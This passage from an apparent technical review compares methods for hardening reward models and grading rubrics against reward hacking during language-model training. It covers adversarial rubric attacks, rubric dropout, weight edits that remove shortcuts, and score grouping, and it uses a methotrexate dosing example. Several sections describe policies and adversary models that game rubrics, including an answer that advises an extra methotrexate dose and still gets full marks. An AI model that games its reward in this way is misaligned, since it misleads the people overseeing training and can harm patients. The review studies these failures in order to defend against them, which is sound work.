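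Refining the rubrics only raised ranking accuracy on pairs of strong answers from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. In longer training runs, the refined rubrics delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

The choice of answers also limits what a rubric can cover. Pairs from the weaker model led to more new penalties for mistakes than pairs from the strong model, probably because weaker answers contain more mistakes. If no answer in the pool recommends daily methotrexate, nothing in this procedure prompts a penalty for it.

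### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repeats an attack and a repair for up to seven rounds. In the attack, a language model deliberately writes a bad answer, one that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect. A judge that cannot see the rubric checks whether the defect is real and harmful. If it is, the model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change.

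An answer to the methotrexate question might exploit the short rubric by stating the weekly schedule correctly and then suggesting an extra tablet on painful days. The rubric would give it full marks. A suitable repair would add a criterion that the answer must not recommend doses outside the weekly schedule.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of general preference pairs, with ties earning half a point:

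| Rubrics | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Revised after the model described possible defects | 71.7% |
| Revised using answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Refined as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| Full RubricArmor method | 77.1% |

Writing out a bad answer worked better than asking a model to criticise its own rubric. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average rising from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark. The benefit depended on which model wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

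The team also trained three small policies on 2,000 general prompts and tested them on the hard subset of HealthBench. RubricArmor gave the highest average across five qualities for all three policies, with gains of 2.0 to 3.3 points over the untrained policies, but the highest accuracy score for only one. Much of the improvement was in communication, completeness and awareness of context, which matter less than accuracy when the question is about a dose.

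Yang and colleagues did not track gold reward during training, so their evidence that the method reduces reward hacking is indirect. They also warn that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. In their tests, the same language model served as attacker, judge and reviewer. If that model had not learned that methotrexate is a weekly drug, it could not recognise the wrong dose as a defect or write a criterion against it.

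### Repairing the reward as training proceeds

A fixed reward cannot respond to what the policy learns. In the subtitle translation experiment, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs helped at first. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates both the rubrics and the training tasks. A language model writes clinical tasks and rubrics from medical reference texts, so the method needs no expert-written examples.

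Before the policy trains on a task, an adversary model tries to earn a high score with an answer that would help nobody. It then attempts the task honestly, this time with no access to the rubric. If the honest answer does not outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the system repairs the rubric. It keeps a proposed merit only if the honest answer has it and the useless one lacks it, and a proposed penalty only if the reverse is true. After at most two repairs, the task enters training even if the adversary still wins. Another model reads the successful attacks and the policy's results, and rewrites the instructions for creating future tasks.

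Nearly 99% of the unrepaired tasks and rubrics were open to such attacks. In about a third of the 12,147 attacks found across medicine, law, finance and science, the answer contained false content that no criterion penalised. Another third exploited loosely worded criteria, such as one requiring that an answer "mentions" a topic.

The main test was HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 37.4 before training. Training on generated tasks without these repairs added 1.8 points, while the full method added 14.2. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 10.9 points higher when trained with the full method than when trained without the repairs.

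In the 9-billion-parameter experiment, most of the gain came from updating the tasks and rubrics during training rather than from the adversary. A version that updated both but had no adversary came within 2.7 points of the full method. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better rewards and how much from better practice material.

Some of the improvement carried over to other professions. The larger model, trained only on medical tasks, gained 6.6 points over its untrained version on difficult legal and finance questions from PRBench, compared with 1.2 points when trained without repairs. On ProfBench, a set of reports in science, finance and consulting, it gained 8.0 points with repairs and 4.7 without, but that test has only 40 tasks.

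### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, ignores a random share of the criteria when computing the reward at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. It scores all outputs for the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Suppose an answer is 6 points ahead of its group's average, and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. On average, the lead falls to 3 points. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, the lead after dropout is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3. If it comes from six criteria worth a point each, the standard deviation is only 1.2. Dropout makes the training signal noisier for an answer whose lead depends on one criterion than for one that is better on many. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

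They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to supply the gold score. The medical run without dropout is the one mentioned earlier, in which the gold score on the hard part of HealthBench peaked near step 240. GPT-4o-mini's score went on rising to 72%. The table also includes a science run, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600:

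| Share of criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ignoring 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing to train with dropout. The peak is hard to identify without a stronger judge, although the self-internalisation gap described earlier may give a usable signal.

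The medical benefit is also uncertain because almost every result comes from one training run. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the late score was 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with half the criteria dropped. A second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The 7-point improvement in science is harder to attribute to chance.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. Ordinary dropout removes each criterion independently, so at a 50% dropout rate, two criteria that test the same thing are both removed only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%. In single-run comparisons, grouping improved gold scores late in training by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

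A medical rubric may also contain one criterion that should decide the result. In the methotrexate rubric, that criterion is the weekly schedule, and ignoring it on half of the steps would weaken the most important signal. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting such criteria but did not test this.

### Removing a known shortcut from a reward model

A conventional reward model computes its score by multiplying an internal description of the output, h, by a list of weights, w. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only these final weights. They collect pairs in which the reward model wrongly prefers a flawed answer, and average the difference in h between the flawed and the correct answers. This gives a direction that represents the shortcut. With several kinds of flaw, there are several directions, and P is the projection onto the space that they span. The new weights are

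w_new = w − α · P · w,

where α sets the strength of the edit. Along any of these directions, the flawed answer's lead is multiplied by 1 − α. At α = 1, the lead disappears. At α = 1.25, a lead of 4 points becomes a deficit of 1. The researchers chose values above 1 for all eight reward models that they edited.

The RewardHackBench benchmark includes 784 pairs of answers about law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys prepared the questions and correct answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. The flaws included unsupported authority, missing steps in the reasoning and deleted caveats. When a caveat had been deleted, one of the eight reward models chose the correct answer only 21% of the time, and the best did so 77% of the time.

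The edit targeted the three or four kinds of professional flaw that each reward model handled worst. It raised average accuracy on these flaws from 62% to 86%, while fine-tuning on a mixture of general pairs and RewardHackBench pairs raised it to 70%. Accuracy on the other kinds of flaw rose by about one percentage point on average but fell slightly for three models. The edit used only about 20 training pairs for each kind of flaw.

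GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed professional answers for both training and testing, so the edit may partly remove GPT-5-mini's rewriting habits. Accuracy also improved on RM-Bench's hard comparisons for seven of the eight reward models, which counts against this explanation. But the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so that test is not fully independent. One reward model improved from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics, so the removed directions can contain useful information.

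Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with an edited reward model. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out judges available only through a company's service. It can only reweight what the reward model already represents, so if the model represents "once a day" and "once a week" almost identically, reweighting will not separate them reliably.

### Treating equally good answers alike

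Some repairs need to remove distinctions. Asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure the two abilities involved separately, ignoring score differences of up to ε:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, if a is better than b)

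specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, if a and b are equally good).

A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still give equally good answers different scores. Suppose bad answers have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and good answers between 1 and 2. Two equally good answers will differ by more than 0.1 in 81% of cases, and training will reinforce whatever causes the difference. Replacing scores below 1 with 0 and scores above 1 with 1 removes these differences while still separating good answers from bad.

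In practice, nobody knows where the boundaries between groups of outputs are, so one method estimates them from the uncertainty of each score. It measures that uncertainty by running the reward model four times with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. It then groups outputs whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount, and uses each group's rank as the reward. This makes training about 15% slower.

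On a set of questions with several correct answers, grouping raised the specificity of a reward model called GRM from 41% to 79%. Its discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%, so the method also erased many real distinctions. Both changes were smaller with the Skywork model.

To test the effect on a policy, the team trained a reward model on data in which 80% of pairs favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedged language. The policy trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first, but later it filled its answers with "possibly" and followed instructions less well. Training on grouped scores limited the hedging and preserved the improvement.

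They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on mixed prompts with four public reward models and two KL penalties. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on MATH, a mathematics benchmark on which the policy started at 47.2%:

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, grouped | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
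| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Viswanathan and colleagues report that grouping never made results significantly worse in 24 comparisons, including some on two other benchmarks. But one of the three runs behind the 33.4% figure collapsed, and the drop does not count as significant because that run made the spread so wide. Grouping helped most with ArmoRM, where training on the raw scores did badly. With reward models that already worked well, it made little difference or made results worse.

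The method could be risky for expert material. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the true statement scored only 0.01 more than the false one, so grouping would almost certainly treat them as equal. Grouping suits subjects with many equally good answers better than questions where one word determines whether an answer is safe.

### Judging on the right differences

Lai and colleagues found that a judge can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two answers and label each as material or immaterial. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both answers and gives a verdict.

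A large Qwen model wrote 50,000 example judgements, from which the new judge learned the format. Reinforcement learning on another 5,000 comparisons then used this reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (share of the reference differences found).

If the large model listed four points and the judge fully matches three of them, a correct verdict scores 0.75 and an incorrect one scores 0. Each claim can match only one reference point, and extra claims do not count, so the judge cannot gain by being vague or listing everything.

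The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The last column gives the share of judgements that reached the correct verdict without the right evidence.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right for the wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

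Rewarding only the verdict made the judge slightly better on the easier benchmark and worse on RM-Bench, where style can mislead it.

The effect on policies was smaller. Chen and colleagues used the judge to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimisation of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test that corrects for length, rose from 36.2% to 42.5%, compared with 41.5% when a Skywork reward model chose the pairs. They did not test the judge in a specialised field or in reinforcement learning, where a policy would have more opportunity to exploit it.

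Listing differences should help with the methotrexate answers, because it would put "once a day" and "once a week" side by side. The judge would still have to identify the correct one. A language model also generated the reference differences, so training could pass on that model's mistakes about which differences matter.

### Ensembles and KL penalties

An ensemble averages several reward models so that their errors partly cancel, but averaging does not remove an error that all the models share, such as a bias towards fluent answers. Suppose each model's error has a random part and a shared part, both with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four models reduces the standard deviation of the total error from 1.41 to 1.12, but no number of models can bring it below 1.

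Viswanathan and colleagues tested a low-compute ensemble that averaged the four scores from their uncertainty estimates. On the average of discriminative ability and specificity, it did no better than the raw score for three of the reward models and about 6 points worse for GRM. Each ensemble's four scores came from versions of a single reward model, so this result is only weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained models, which share fewer errors.

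A stronger KL penalty does not change how the reward model ranks outputs. In the MATH results, raising β from 0.01 to 0.05 recovered most of the lost accuracy with raw GRM scores, from 39.5% to 48.5%. With ArmoRM, accuracy stayed near 20%.

### Expert time and types of error

| Repair | Error it addresses | Expert time in the tests | Policy trained in a specialised field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining rubrics on strong answers | Ties between strong answers | None | Yes, medicine and finance |
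| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | None | No, but tested on medicine |
| Recursive Reward Improvement | Missing or vague criteria, unsuitable tasks | None | Yes, medicine |
| Rubric Dropout | Reliance on a few easy criteria | None | Yes, medicine and science |
| HARVE | Known shortcuts | About 20 reviewed pairs per flaw, plus test pairs | No |
| Grouping scores | False distinctions | None | No |
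| RightDiff | Correct verdicts for wrong reasons | None beyond existing labels | No |
| Stronger verifier | Credit for criteria not met | None, but higher running costs | Yes, medicine and science |

Two repairs from earlier sections also took little expert time. Training on automatically labelled legal pairs had mixed results. Simple rules prevented a collapse in translation because the developers already knew which errors to look for.

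No repair in the table reliably supplies a fact that both the reward model and the language model helping to repair it lack. Recursive Reward Improvement comes closest, since it draws on medical reference texts. An expert can supply such a fact quickly. In the short methotrexate rubric, deducting 4 points for recommending daily use would be enough to score the answer with the wrong dose below the vague one. At two minutes per prompt, checking the 5,000 medical prompts in *Chasing the Tail* for one such criterion each would take about 167 hours. Checking only prompts where an error could injure someone, such as those about doses or urgent symptoms, would take less time.
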